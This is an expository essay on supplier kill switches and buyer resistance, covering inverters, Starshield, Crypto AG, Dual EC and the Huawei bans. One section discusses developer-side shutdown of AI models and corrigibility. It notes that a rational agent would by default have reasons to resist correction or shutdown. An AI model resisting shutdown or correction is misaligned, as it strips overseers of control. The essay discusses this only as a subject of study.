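# Buyer resistance to remote kill switches, and what it implies for shutting down deployed AI

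## How a supplier can switch off a product it has sold

A vendor kill switch is any way a supplier can stop a product from working after delivery. It can be a command sent over a network or, more slowly, a refusal to send spare parts. Makers of phones, solar equipment, satellite links and AI models all have some form of this power. Some buyers want suppliers to have it, many never think about it, and a few, including governments, have refused products because of it.

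The iPhone has a form of kill switch that serves its owner. Turning on the Find My service also turns on Activation Lock, which ties the phone to the owner's account. Apple (2025) describes the lock as a way to discourage theft, since a thief can get little for a phone that cannot be set up again. Each time somebody activates or restores a phone, it checks with Apple's activation servers whether the lock is on, and if so, it requires the owner's password or passcode.

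In November 2024, some American households' solar inverters, which turn current from the panels into household current, stopped working and showed an error message. The hardware and software came from the Chinese manufacturer Deye, and the stoppage arose from a dispute about where distributors could sell its products. According to heise online's *Photovoltaics*, Deye said that its contracts barred distributors from selling models in the United States that lacked US safety certification, and that an authorisation check inside the machines had triggered the message without human involvement. Deye denied having controlled the inverters remotely and said "a few" were affected. EG4 Electronics (2024), a competing supplier, wrote that the on-screen messages also mentioned exclusivity agreements, which suggests a commercial motive as well as a safety one.

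The phone and the inverters both run a check and don't work if it fails. The phone's owner decides whether the lock is on, but Deye set the conditions for the inverters and the buyers had no say.

### Five routes to control

In *The Tethered Economy*, the legal scholars Hoofnagle, Kesari and Perzanowski call a product "tethered" if it keeps a persistent link to its seller. Most discussion of kill switches is about tethered products, but a supplier can also stop a product that has no such link, given enough time.

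A supplier can most directly switch off a product with a remote disable, a command sent over a network that stops the product or removes one of its functions. An owner can avoid a simple command by keeping the product offline. To prevent this, designers can make the product stop unless it regularly receives permission to continue. The arrangement is a lockout if the supplier discloses it and ties it to a stated event, such as a missed payment or a theft report.

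A software update can disable a product more permanently. Revolv sold a $300 hub for controlling lights, garage doors and home security, with a "lifetime subscription" to updates. Nest, a Google-owned company, bought Revolv in 2014. In April 2016 it announced that the hub would stop working after an update on 15 May, as Vice's *The internet of hackable things you don't own* recounts. Less drastic changes are more common. Truth in Advertising, a consumer group, warns that manufacturers can use the same control over software to remove an advertised feature or require a subscription for it. An owner who can refuse an update keeps the old functions by doing so, but also misses security fixes.

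A supplier can also degrade a product without sending it a command, by withholding updates, data, parts or licences. This is called supply dependence, and owning the product is a weak defence against it. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) notes that a state or company may own an AI facility and still rely on somebody else's software and updates to operate it. The standard military example is the F-35 fighter, for which Marinero (2026), in *The F-35's Software Dependencies*, describes operational control "without a literal kill switch". How soon the loss matters depends on how long existing supplies remain useful. A stock of spare parts may last months or years, while a missile warning is useless within minutes. In October 2026 Ukraine said that for several days it had not received vital American intelligence on incoming ballistic missiles. The United States denied withholding anything, according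 to Cook (2026), in *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits*, though it had cut off intelligence in early 2025 while pressing for peace talks.

To switch off an online service, a supplier may not need to disable anything on the customer's side. A customer of a hosted AI model sends requests to a data centre and gets answers back, so the supplier can cut off one customer or all of them by no longer answering. Satellite internet works in much the same way. If the supplier ends the service, the customer's dish is intact but has no connection.

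The last route is a backdoor, a means of access hidden from a system's owner. Lenovo used to sell computers with a preinstalled program called Superfish, which inserted advertisements into search results. According to the World Economic Forum's *The devices we use are sending us back to the Middle Ages* (2017), it did this by intercepting web traffic without the user's knowledge, including connections to banks that users believed were secure. Superfish did not shut laptops down, but an owner who does not know about hidden access cannot tell what else it would allow, and cannot prepare for its use.

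| Route | Does it need a live connection? | How soon does the product stop? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remote disable command | Yes, when the command arrives; no, if the product stops by default without fresh permission | Seconds or minutes after the command, or when the permission runs out |
| Software update | Only while the update installs | On installation, sometimes after weeks of notice |
| Withheld data or parts | No, except for live data feeds | Minutes for live data, months or years for parts |
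| Suspended online service | Yes, the product never works without one | At once |
| Hidden backdoor | Usually, though a built-in timer would work offline | At once, at a moment the owner cannot foresee |

### Four questions that public debate runs together

In July 2026 the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, sent American diplomats a cable asking them to rebut talk of a tech kill switch. "There is no government 'magic button'," it read. Two European lawmakers, Christophe Grudler and Aura Salla, had warned that the United States held "a real 'kill-switch' over essential technologies". The Next Web's *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to play down fears* (2026) reports both statements, which could both be true. Rubio was denying that US officials have a device for turning off machines abroad. The lawmakers feared that a foreign government could have technology switched off overnight. The US government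 needs only a legal power to give orders to American companies to do that, and it had used such a power in June.

Separating four questions clears up much of the confusion: whether the capability exists, who can order its use, whether the supplier told the buyer, and whether anyone has ever used it. The answer to one is weak evidence about the others.

SpaceX can restrict terminals already in use on Starshield, the military-grade sister service to its Starlink satellite internet. On 14 October 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist in military communications, reported that Starshield terminals on drones now worked only at speeds up to 100 miles per hour, about half the speed at which some of Ukraine's most-used drones had been flying. The Insider's *SpaceX limits StarShield speeds on Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones* (2026) quotes him as saying that Ukrainian forces had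 no warning and that the limit disrupted a number of missions.

Who gave the order is much less clear. Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, at first said that the US government owned and controlled Starshield, and that the military and ultimately the president decided on any limits. About ten days later he wrote that SpaceX had enforced its own terms, closing a gap that Ukrainian troops had used for drone strikes. *Full speed returned to Ukraine's satellite links on Saturday morning* (Zoria, 2026) reports both accounts. In November Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, said SpaceX denied that any restrictions were in place and blamed a technical issue.

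Accounts conflict even on whether the limits were still in use. Zoria reported full speed restored on 24 October. Three weeks later, two Ukrainian soldiers told Cook that the limits were still in place. The US government had made no public comment.

People whom nobody authorised may also be able to order a shutdown. A presentation from Idaho National Laboratory describes how researchers found that they could generate access tokens for any account on Solarman, a platform for managing solar installations with a claimed 195 gigawatts of capacity. Even if the supplier is honest, the buyer is still at risk if a stranger can log in as the customer.

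### Hold-up, and why a promise may not be enough

Economists worked out the commercial side of this problem well before products had network connections. Hold-up means using a buyer's dependence after the purchase to extract new terms. A buyer can also hold up a supplier. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Economic Governance* (2009) describes a supplier that must buy specialised machinery to serve one customer and worries that the customer will demand a lower price once the money is spent.

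Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, give a numerical example of a buyer exploiting a supplier after installation. A printer installs a press for a publisher at $5,500 a day. The press costs $4,000 a day to pay off and $1,500 to run, so the printer just breaks even. The next-best customer would pay only $3,500. Once the press is in place, the publisher can push the price down to almost $3,500, extracting nearly $2,000 a day, because the printer would do no better by leaving.

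The printer can also demand more money from a newspaper that depends on its press and has no other available at short notice, and threaten to remove the press if the newspaper refuses. Removing it would break the contract, and a court might forbid it, but Klein and colleagues argue that the threat is still credible because even a very short stoppage costs a newspaper so much. They suggest that this is why newspapers generally own their presses while book publishers, whose books can be printed later, generally do not. Being able to disable the press remotely makes the printer's threat easier to carry out, since nobody has to haul the press away.

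The risk of hold-up harms buyers even if hold-up never happens. A wary buyer pays for standby equipment it would not otherwise want, or avoids tailoring its operations to the better product.

No contract covers every eventuality, which is one difficulty with relying on a supplier's contractual promise never to use the switch. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016) explains the insight of the economist Oliver Hart and his collaborators that if a contract cannot specify what happens in each case, it has to specify who decides when the parties disagree, and that whoever decides has the stronger bargaining position. A supplier with a working switch has something close to that position whatever the contract's terms, because it can act first, and the buyer must then go to court with the product already off.

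The promise may also outlive the company that made it. Revolv's customers had a lifetime subscription, and then Revolv had a new owner.

According to Klein and colleagues, the prospect of losing future business is mostly what keeps suppliers honest. This is a real restraint. EG4 and its partner Luxpowertek evidently thought that buyers cared, since they publicly reaffirmed their commitment to customers in the same month as the inverter stoppages. But the restraint works only if the supplier wants to keep selling to the same people and is the one deciding whether to switch the product off.

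### The supplier's government

A company must obey the law where it is based, and a sincere promise from its management cannot bind the state. In *Weaponized Interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) studied how governments exploit this authority over companies. Many global networks have a few central points through which most traffic passes. A state with jurisdiction over those points, and with domestic institutions suited to using them, can gather information from the network or cut others off from it. Farrell and Newman call cutting others off the "chokepoint effect".

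In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told the AI developer Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) stresses that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy. Checking Anthropic's finances, record and intentions would not have revealed this risk to a customer.

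People disagree about how worried foreign buyers should be. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, thinks the fear is overblown because the June order was a hasty reaction to an alleged security flaw, and a White House that wanted to coerce its allies has less self-destructive ways to do it than shutting off its most profitable companies. That is a fair point about motive, but it is less reassuring to buyers because customers lost the service whatever the motive was. Reiners also reports that the EU's most senior digital official asked first for guaranteed access on a visit to Washington that summer, and went home without it.

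### What buyers say and what they do

What buyers say against a product (stated resistance) can differ greatly from what they cancel, avoid or replace (revealed resistance). In August 2026, TechRadar's *75% of European businesses fear a US tech kill switch* reported that three in four European businesses feared an American kill switch as much as a ransomware attack, and that they were unprepared for one. Three months later, *Dependencies that once delivered efficiency* (Shepherd, 2026) reported analysts' warnings that leaving foreign technology might not be feasible.

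Actions are better evidence than survey answers, but a cancelled order does not by itself show that the buyer objected to a kill switch. Suppose a European company replaces an American AI model with a Chinese one whose trained parameters are public, so that it can run its own copy. It may have wanted to escape the US government's reach, or just to save money, since Reiners describes the Chinese models as comparable in performance and much cheaper to run. Regulation can also restrict what buyers can choose. The US communications regulator has put foreign-produced power inverters on its Covered List of equipment it treats as a national security risk. SunSpec, a solar industry standards body, explains that to count as domestic, an inverter now has to be made in the United States, generally with at least 65 percent domestic components by cost. If American homeowners buy fewer Chinese inverters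 from now on, we will learn little from that about what they fear. A buyer that paid extra, or accepted a worse product, to avoid the switch would be stronger evidence.

Buyers can object to a kill switch and still keep buying, so continued buying doesn't imply consent. Zelensky has protested loudly about Starshield, but Ukrainian troops still use it because they lack a good outside option (the best alternative available to a buyer that refuses the product). Other buyers stay because they judge the expected loss from a shutdown (its probability times the damage it would do) to be smaller than what they would lose by leaving.

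### Shutting down an AI model

Developer-side shutdown is an AI developer's power to withdraw or stop a model that others are using. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) places it at the far end of a range of measures that includes blocking particular users, capping a model's output and removing features. All of these require the developer to control access, so they are largely unenforceable for open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public and which anyone can run.

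Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to accept correction and shutdown by those responsible for it. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) apply the word to a system that cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, even though a rational agent would by default have reasons to resist. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate principals, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction, including malicious ones.

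A developer can cut off customers' access even to a model that would resist correction if it could. But it may be unable to shut down a corrigible model running on somebody else's computer, even though the model wouldn't resist. Corrigibility also leaves open who should do the correcting. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) warns that whoever controls the updates could turn a broadly beneficial system towards narrow private interests, and suggests regulation or oversight bodies as possible safeguards.

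## Secret supplier access: Crypto AG and Dual EC

Buyers cannot object to a backdoor they do not know about, so the informative cases are those in which they came to suspect one. Customers of Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines for diplomatic and military messages, had suspicions for decades. The company sold to more than 120 countries, and from 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly owned it. The Washington Post reporter Greg Miller, who obtained the CIA's internal history of the operation, describes the operation in NPR's *Uncovering The CIA's Audacious Operation That Gave Them Access To State Secrets*.

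The two agencies each paid half of the roughly $7 million price for the company and hid their ownership behind a Liechtenstein law firm and a German trustee. Only a few people at the company knew who owned it. The CIA bought out its partner in 1994 and carried on alone until 2018.

### Machines that only looked secure

At first the Americans mostly controlled which customers could buy which machines. Crypto AG's founder, Boris Hagelin, withheld his best models from countries on a list, and from 1960 the CIA paid him for the lost sales. The switch to electronic machines made a better method possible. The company's engineers had little experience with electronic circuits, so the National Security Agency (NSA), the US government's codebreaking agency, designed the ciphers for them.

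An electronic cipher machine turns a short secret key into a long stream of random-looking bits and mixes the stream with the message. According to Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, an NSA mathematician, Peter Jenks, worked out how to build a circuit whose stream would look random to an outsider but that the NSA could exploit. One voice encryptor hid its key in the signal that opened each transmission. The other machines instead used encryption that was weaker than it seemed, and somebody who knew about the weakness could break it with enough computing power.

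By 1977 the NSA was reading about 57 percent of the enciphered messages it intercepted. The agency estimated that without Crypto AG the figure would have been 29 percent or less. The company's buyers included Iran, almost all of Latin America and most of the Middle East and Africa. NATO members were supposed to get secure versions, but the NSA kept removing allies from the protected list over German objections, including Italy, Spain, Greece and Türkiye.

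The Soviet Union and China never bought the machines because, according to Miller, they would not trust their secrets to a Western company and could build their own equipment.

### Why customers kept buying

Several customers found real weaknesses. By 1976 the Italians and Egyptians had discovered that one model's cipher was poor and demanded an explanation. Crypto AG took the machines back and fitted a new cipher, unique to each customer, which the NSA could still read, though with more effort. An honest manufacturer would have handled a faulty product in much the same way, so customers could infer almost nothing from the repair about whether the fault was deliberate.

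Argentina's navy found a weakness in a later model in 1979 and accepted a similar repair. After losing the Falklands War in 1982, the Argentines learned that their communications had been broken. They summoned Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematician at the company who was secretly working with the agencies. Widman told them that only an outdated voice scrambler had failed and that their main machines were unbreakable. "The Argentines swallowed hard but kept buying," according to the CIA history quoted in the Buenos Aires Times.

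Switching to another supplier was harder than it looked. When Chile threatened to buy from a competitor, Datotek, Widman replied that Datotek would not get an export licence, knowing that the NSA could block one. Egypt did switch, to the Austrian firm Mils Electronic, which the BND controlled. Crypto Museum is unsure whether the agencies could weaken Mils's products, since most of the products used a method that is unbreakable if used properly. *Operation Rubicon* (Dobson, 2020) names four German companies developing encryption technology under BND control. Gretag, a Swiss rival that stayed independent, faced a disinformation campaign claiming that its devices had vulnerabilities.

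The surest way for a country to avoid secret supplier access was to make its own cipher machines. Crypto AG's Iraqi market largely disappeared once Saddam Hussein insisted on domestic production, but few customers had the mathematicians needed to do this.

Some buyers may also have been concerned about eavesdroppers other than the NSA. In 1979 the Argentines asked for the ability to attack their neighbours' communications, and for a promise that Crypto AG would not tell those neighbours about the flaw. A machine whose messages the NSA can read may still keep them secret from a neighbouring country. If customers reasoned this way, continuing to buy was less foolish than it looks now.

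### The salesman and the inquiry

In March 1992 Iran arrested Hans Bühler, one of Crypto AG's best salesmen, and held him for nine months. Accounts differ on why. Miller says the interrogators pressed him about what was wrong with the devices. Crypto Museum's *Hans Bühler* lists accusations of spying, bribery, illegal contacts and illegal use of alcohol, but none about rigged equipment. It says the CIA concluded that Iran wanted a bargaining chip for an Iranian arrested in Switzerland. Bühler told his captors about his Iranian contacts, which led to another 15 arrests, but he couldn't tell them about the rigging or the company's real owners because he didn't know about either.

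The BND supplied $1 million in bail. Crypto AG fired Bühler two months after his return, and he began telling journalists that the machines were rigged. Swiss police investigated and found no grounds to continue. That finding deserves little weight because a Swiss military intelligence official had told the CIA that he could ensure the official results showed no manipulation. In December 1995 the Baltimore Sun published minutes showing that an NSA cryptographer had attended a 1975 meeting with the company's staff.

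Even then, most customers stayed. About half a dozen of the roughly 60 active government customers suspended or cancelled contracts, according to the CIA history later reported by the Washington Post. Iran resumed buying almost immediately.

The Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF published the full story in February 2020. Schneier on Security's *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA* (2020) said that this wasn't really news and that only the documents were new. The governments that had been spied on said very little, and Swissinfo suggests this was because any comment would have admitted their own negligence. So public complaints can understate how much a backdoor bothers buyers, though they can also overstate it.

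*The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020) translates the findings that a Swiss parliamentary committee published that November. The committee found that Swiss intelligence had known since 1993 that foreign agencies owned the company, and had itself used the weak ciphers to read other countries' messages. The committee considered the cooperation legal but thought it wrong that successive defence ministers had not known. It also advised the government against buying encryption from foreign suppliers. It believed Swiss agencies had received secure machines from Crypto AG because they could inspect the devices and influence their design. But buying from a Swiss company did not guarantee security, since a second one, which SRF identified as Omnisec, had sold insecure equipment to federal agencies and to the bank UBS.

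### Dual EC: a backdoor with a lock

If a spy agency can exploit a weak cipher, others can too. The Swiss did, and so did the Dutch navy, which according to Crypto Museum helped the British read Argentine messages in 1982 after the NSA had refused. By contrast, Dual EC, a random number generator that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) standardised in 2006, could contain a backdoor that worked only for the holder of a secret number.

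Encryption software needs random numbers to make keys, and anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. Dual EC generates these numbers using an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding two points to get a third. For a point Q and a positive whole number s, sQ is the sum of s copies of Q. A computer can calculate sQ quickly even when s is enormous, but recovering s from Q and sQ was impractical with the methods known when NIST adopted Dual EC as a standard.

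The standard supplies two fixed points, P and Q, and the generator keeps a secret number s, its state. Each round has two steps:

1. Compute the point sQ and output its x-coordinate, leaving off the first 16 bits.
2. Compute the point sP and use its x-coordinate as the next state.

Now suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number d for which P = dQ. Seeing an output, this person tries all 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits and so recovers a short list of candidates for the point sQ. Multiplying the right candidate by d gives

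d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP,

and the x-coordinate of sP is the generator's next state. The following output shows which candidate was right. From then on the attacker can predict everything the generator produces, without ever having learned s. This matters in practice because secure connections commonly send some random numbers in the open and use later ones as secret keys.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two Microsoft researchers, presented this attack at a cryptography conference in August 2007. In their experiments, 32 bytes of output were always enough to identify the state. They said they were not accusing NIST of planting a backdoor and did not know whether the designer had been aware of the problem. But it is easy to create a pair of points with a known d, and the standard did not show that its points were generated another way. Nobody has published the d for those points, so there is still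 no public mathematical proof that the NSA holds it.

The warning had little effect on what people bought. The security company RSA had made Dual EC the default generator in its widely used BSAFE software library, and it remained the default for six years after the warning. In September 2013 newspapers reported, citing documents leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards. Dual EC was the obvious candidate. NIST promptly advised against using it, and RSA told customers to stop. That December, Reuters reported that RSA had received $10 million from the NSA in a deal that made Dual EC the default. RSA denied having knowingly weakened its products. NIST dropped Dual EC from the revised standard in 2015.

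Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, used Dual EC in its NetScreen firewalls, but with its own point Q. In December 2015 it announced that it had found unauthorised code in the firewalls' software. *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (Stephen Checkoway and colleagues, 2016) showed that somebody had replaced Juniper's Q in 2012. An intruder who had chosen the new Q so as to know the matching d could passively decrypt traffic that customers sent through the firewalls' private connections. Juniper had meant a second generator to scramble Dual EC's output before anyone saw it, but a programming error skipped that step.

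The mechanism was already in the product, so the intruder could take it over by changing one constant. Bloomberg reported in 2021 that a hacking group linked to the Chinese government had made the change. If so, a rival of the United States used a design widely attributed to American intelligence against an American company's customers.

### What buyers did after the Snowden disclosures

The Snowden documents gave foreign buyers reason to distrust American technology in general. In November 2013 Cisco, the largest maker of network equipment, reported that quarterly orders had fallen 25 percent in Brazil and 30 percent in Russia from a year earlier. It is hard to say how much of this was due to the disclosures, because emerging economies were slowing at the time. Rob Lloyd, a senior Cisco executive, said the disclosures were making customers pause but were not having a material effect. Cisco's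 total revenue fell about 3 percent in the financial year that ended in July 2014, to $47.1 billion, then rose to $49.2 billion the next year.

Brazil also chose the Gripen, made by Sweden's Saab, over Boeing's F/A-18 that December, in a deal for 36 fighters worth about $4.5 billion. Reports that the NSA had spied on President Dilma Rousseff had angered the government, and an unnamed official told Reuters that this had ruined Boeing's chances. The official reasons were performance, cost and technology transfer, and they can't be dismissed, since France's Rafale lost as well. The Gripen also has an American engine, so choosing it still left Brazil dependent on the United States.

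Forecast losses in cloud computing, in which customers rent storage and processing in a supplier's data centres, were much larger. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, estimated in August 2013 that American providers would lose $22 billion to $35 billion in foreign sales over three years. He drew partly on a survey in which 10 percent of respondents outside the United States said they had cancelled a project with an American provider. James Staten, an analyst at Forrester, thought the loss to the industry could reach $180 billion.

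Revenue at Amazon's cloud business, the market leader, instead rose from about $3 billion in 2013 to $12 billion in 2016. That doesn't quite refute Castro, because the figure includes American customers and sales might have grown faster without Snowden's disclosures. Market share is a better test, since the forecast assumed that foreign rivals would gain. Most European customers kept buying from American providers, and local providers' share of the European cloud market fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022, according to Synergy Research, which tracks the industry.

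### Spying, switching off, and the value of a denial

A backdoor for reading messages is not a kill switch, and its owner usually wants the product to keep working. The CIA even paid for sales efforts in countries where Crypto AG would not otherwise have made money. But hidden access can also give control over the product. Juniper's unauthorised code also included a master password that an intruder could use to log in to a firewall as its administrator and shut it down.

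These cases also make it harder for later suppliers to reassure customers. Crypto AG's chief executive dismissed the allegations in 1995 as "pure invention", but they were true. Bühler was presumably sincere when he told the Iranians that his machines were sound, but he was wrong. When Nvidia said in 2025 that its chips had no kill switches or backdoors, a customer who knew this history could believe that the spokesman was honest and still be unsure about the chips. Examining the product would give the customer better evidence, but that can fail too. Juniper had its own source code and still took about three years to notice that somebody had changed the constant.

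## The exclusion of Huawei and ZTE from telecom networks

Every maker of network equipment has a good deal of ordinary, disclosed access to what it has sold. Governments that excluded the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE from their mobile networks objected to the two companies having this access because the Chinese state could give them orders. Most of these governments published no evidence of a backdoor.

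### Why an operator depends on its equipment maker

In a mobile network, base stations exchange radio signals with phones. A transport network carries the traffic to the core, which checks each subscriber's identity and routes calls and data. Much of a 5G network is software, which its maker keeps updating to fix bugs and close security holes. An operator can test an update before installing it but can't realistically review all the code each time. The maker's engineers often log in remotely to diagnose faults. The management system, which usually comes from the same maker as the base stations, can change the settings on thousands of base stations at once.

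Switching makers partway through is also hard. Most early 5G networks relied on 4G base stations to set up connections, and 4G and 5G equipment from different makers often worked badly together. An operator with Huawei's 4G equipment therefore had a strong reason to buy Huawei's 5G equipment, and a government that bans only the 5G equipment may force the operator to replace both.

Operators used to limit the risk by keeping Huawei out of the core and using it only at the edge, in the base stations. This works less well if sensitive functions move towards the edge, which can happen in 5G because some services need such fast responses that the processing has to be near the user. Australian officials concluded that the distinction between core and edge would eventually disappear, while British officials thought they could keep the sensitive functions in a few protected places. This disagreement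 largely explains why the two countries at first reached different decisions.

### Spying or disruption

Encryption is a fairly good defence against a spying supplier. If a company encrypts its traffic, somebody who controls the network can see who is communicating with whom, but not what they say. Encryption doesn't help if the network stops working, and a supplier could stop it without hidden access by sending a faulty update.

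Officials usually cited both spying and disruption, but they differed in which they emphasized. American officials talked mostly about spying. In 2019 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo warned that the United States might not share information with countries that put Huawei equipment in critical systems. Australian officials put more weight on disruption, because they expected power, water and health services to depend on 5G. Germany's interior minister, Nancy Faeser, cited "the risks of sabotage and espionage" when she announced restrictions in 2024, according to the Federal Ministry of the Interior's *Greater security and technological sovereignty for the German 5G mobile network* (2024).

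### Australia and the United States

On 23 August 2018 the Australian government told carriers that they might fail to protect their 5G networks if they used suppliers likely to be subject to "extrajudicial directions from a foreign government". It named no company, but Huawei announced the same day that the government had banned it and ZTE. The government also said it had found no combination of technical controls that would reduce the risk enough.

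Simeon Gilding, a former senior official at the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, later described how the agency reached this view. Its staff asked what they could do to another country's network if they had the legal power to direct its 5G supplier. They concluded that they could do a great deal without anyone noticing, and that the victim would already have spent too much to back out. They then tried to design defences against such an attacker and could not find adequate ones. This is better evidence than a general suspicion of China because the staff were professionals at attacking networks, although outsiders cannot check it.

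In the United States, the largest carriers had mostly avoided Huawei since a congressional committee warned against it in 2012. Small rural carriers bought its equipment because it was cheap. An August 2018 law barred federal agencies from buying Huawei and ZTE equipment and, from 2020, from contracting with companies that used it. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the industry, stopped carriers from spending federal subsidies on the equipment, and in 2022 it stopped approving new models for sale.

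Congress also set up the "rip and replace" programme to pay small carriers to replace the Huawei and ZTE equipment they already had. It provided $1.9 billion, but the FCC approved $4.98 billion in costs, so at first carriers could recover only about 40 percent of their approved costs. In December 2024, more than four years after creating the programme, Congress let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion from the Treasury and repay it by auctioning radio spectrum. The auction raised about $3.5 billion (Stan, 2026, *A US spectrum auction just raised $3.5B to pay for ripping out*), and the FCC repaid the loan in September 2026 (Krishnan, 2026, *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury after Spectrum Auction Pays Off Rip-and-Replace*).

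Even a funded removal can be hard to verify. Law360's *Utah Broadband Settles FCC Probe Over Lost Huawei Gear* describes a provider that could not confirm it had properly destroyed its foreign equipment and paid $11,000 to settle. The FCC has also announced plans to extend its list of banned equipment to components, according to Law360's *FCC Wants To Extend Covered List's Reach To Components*.

### How the United States stopped ZTE

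ZTE lost its American suppliers a few months before Australia's decision. The company had pleaded guilty in 2017 to illegally shipping American technology to Iran, and agreed to pay a large fine and discipline the employees responsible. In April 2018 the US Commerce Department found that ZTE had lied about the discipline and paid most of those employees their full bonuses. The department barred American companies from supplying ZTE for seven years.

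ZTE used American chips and optical parts in its network equipment, and its phones ran Google's Android software. On 9 May, less than four weeks after the order, the company, which had about 75,000 employees, announced that its main operating activities had ceased. This was a pure case of supply dependence, because nobody had sent a command to any ZTE machine. The order stopped the company within weeks because a manufacturer can't finish a product without every essential chip.

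President Trump then said he was working with President Xi to get ZTE back into business, and linked the case to trade talks. ZTE paid a $1 billion penalty, put another $400 million in escrow, replaced its board and accepted compliance monitors chosen by the Commerce Department. The ban ended in July. This resembles hold-up, though ZTE had broken the law and then violated its settlement.

ZTE's customers were exposed too. MTN, a large African operator with ZTE equipment in its networks, said it was working on contingency plans. A US government order threatened its supply even though it had bought from a Chinese company.

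### Britain's reversal

In January 2020 the British government decided to keep Huawei out of the 5G core but let it supply up to 35 percent of the rest of the network. Britain knew Huawei's equipment unusually well, since a dedicated centre had been inspecting its code for years. In May the United States tightened its export rules so that Huawei could no longer have its own chip designs made abroad with American technology. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre concluded that it could no longer vouch for the security of Huawei's products, because the company would have to redesign them around other chips.

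In July the government banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of 2020 and ordered them to remove all Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. It expected the year's decisions to delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion.

The official reason for the reversal was therefore the damage a third country had done to Huawei's supply chain, not spying or sabotage by Huawei. The Trump administration and many Conservative members of parliament had already been pressing for a ban, so the chip problem may have been partly a convenient reason to give in.

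### Germany's compromise

Germany had more Chinese equipment to remove. Strand Consult, a Danish consultancy, estimated that it made up 59 percent of the country's 5G radio network in 2022, four years after Australia's ban. In 2023 the interior ministry proposed limits, according to a paper from the Bundestag, the German parliament. Operators would have had to remove critical Chinese components from the core by January 2026 and cut the Chinese share of their access networks, the part that connects to phones, to 25 percent by October 2026. Chinese components would have been banned entirely around Berlin and Bonn, where many ministries are. Operators warned of disruption and legal action, according to Reuters' *Germany weighs curbs on Huawei*.

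The contracts the government signed with Deutsche Telekom, Vodafone and Telefónica in July 2024 were much milder. The operators agreed to remove critical Huawei and ZTE components from their 5G cores by the end of 2026, which required little change because they had already largely kept Chinese equipment out of those cores. By the end of 2029 they must also replace the critical functions of the two companies' management systems, which heise online's *5G networks* describes as the software that controls antennas and base stations. They could mostly keep the base stations.

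This makes some sense as a way to remove a kill switch, since it takes away the place from which somebody could most easily shut down many base stations at once. But each base station still runs its maker's software and needs updates, so some dependence on the maker remains.

The German regulator now seems to think that the compromise left too much Chinese equipment in place. *Huawei-Verbot im 5G-Netz* (dasTECHNO, November 2026) reported that the Federal Network Agency plans to classify all functions of 5G base stations as critical, which would allow the interior ministry to ban Chinese ones. The agency reportedly reasoned that base stations perform central security and control functions, that foreign states might influence them, and that a fault could cause an outage beyond a single region. All the network operators called the classification disproportionate. The agency has not set a date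 for the final version.

A radio fault that caused a total outage at Deutsche Bahn, the national railway, in June also made disruption easier to imagine. dpa-AFX's *Forderungen nach Verbot chinesischer Teile in kritischer Infrastruktur* (2026) reports that German politicians called for excluding Chinese components from critical infrastructure after the outage.

### The European Union's draft law

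In 2020 the EU issued the 5G Security Toolbox, which advised member countries to restrict high-risk suppliers. By mid-2023 only ten of the 27 had done so. On 20 January 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed binding rules in a revision of the Cybersecurity Act. Once the EU listed a supplier as high-risk, mobile operators would have at most 36 months to remove its components from the key parts of their networks, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026). The draft covers 18 sectors, including energy and transport.

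National governments have been weakening the draft. They asked for a more flexible deadline based on the security risk and the available alternatives, according to Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers from 5G*. Around the end of November, they also dropped a provision for designating whole countries as cybersecurity risks because they feared Chinese economic retaliation. The draft keeps the power to ban or remove individual companies' equipment, according to Kitson (2026), *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security*.

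The fear of retaliation has a basis, since the Swedish manufacturer Ericsson's share of a large Chinese 5G tender fell from about 11 percent to about 2 percent after Sweden banned Huawei from its 5G networks in 2020. As of early December 2026 the revised act is still a draft, and the governments must agree on a text with the European Parliament.

### Huawei's reply

Huawei says that nobody has proved that it sabotaged a customer's network or planted a backdoor. It has opened centres where customers can examine its code. In 2019 its chairman, Liang Hua, offered to sign "no-spy agreements" with governments. That year its founder, Ren Zhengfei, also offered to license its 5G technology to a Western company, which could then have changed the code and made the equipment without Huawei. This would have dealt with the problem of control much better than a promise not to spy, but no company accepted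 the offer.

The one serious published allegation about updates is a 2021 Bloomberg report that Australian intelligence had found malicious code in a software update for Huawei equipment at an Australian operator in 2012. The code reportedly copied communications, sent them to China and deleted itself. Huawei denied this, and no government has released the evidence. When German members of parliament asked about incidents and vulnerabilities in Huawei components, the government refused to answer on grounds of state security, according to heise online's *5G Security Network*. Huawei can reasonably complain that this secrecy prevents it from rebutting the evidence.

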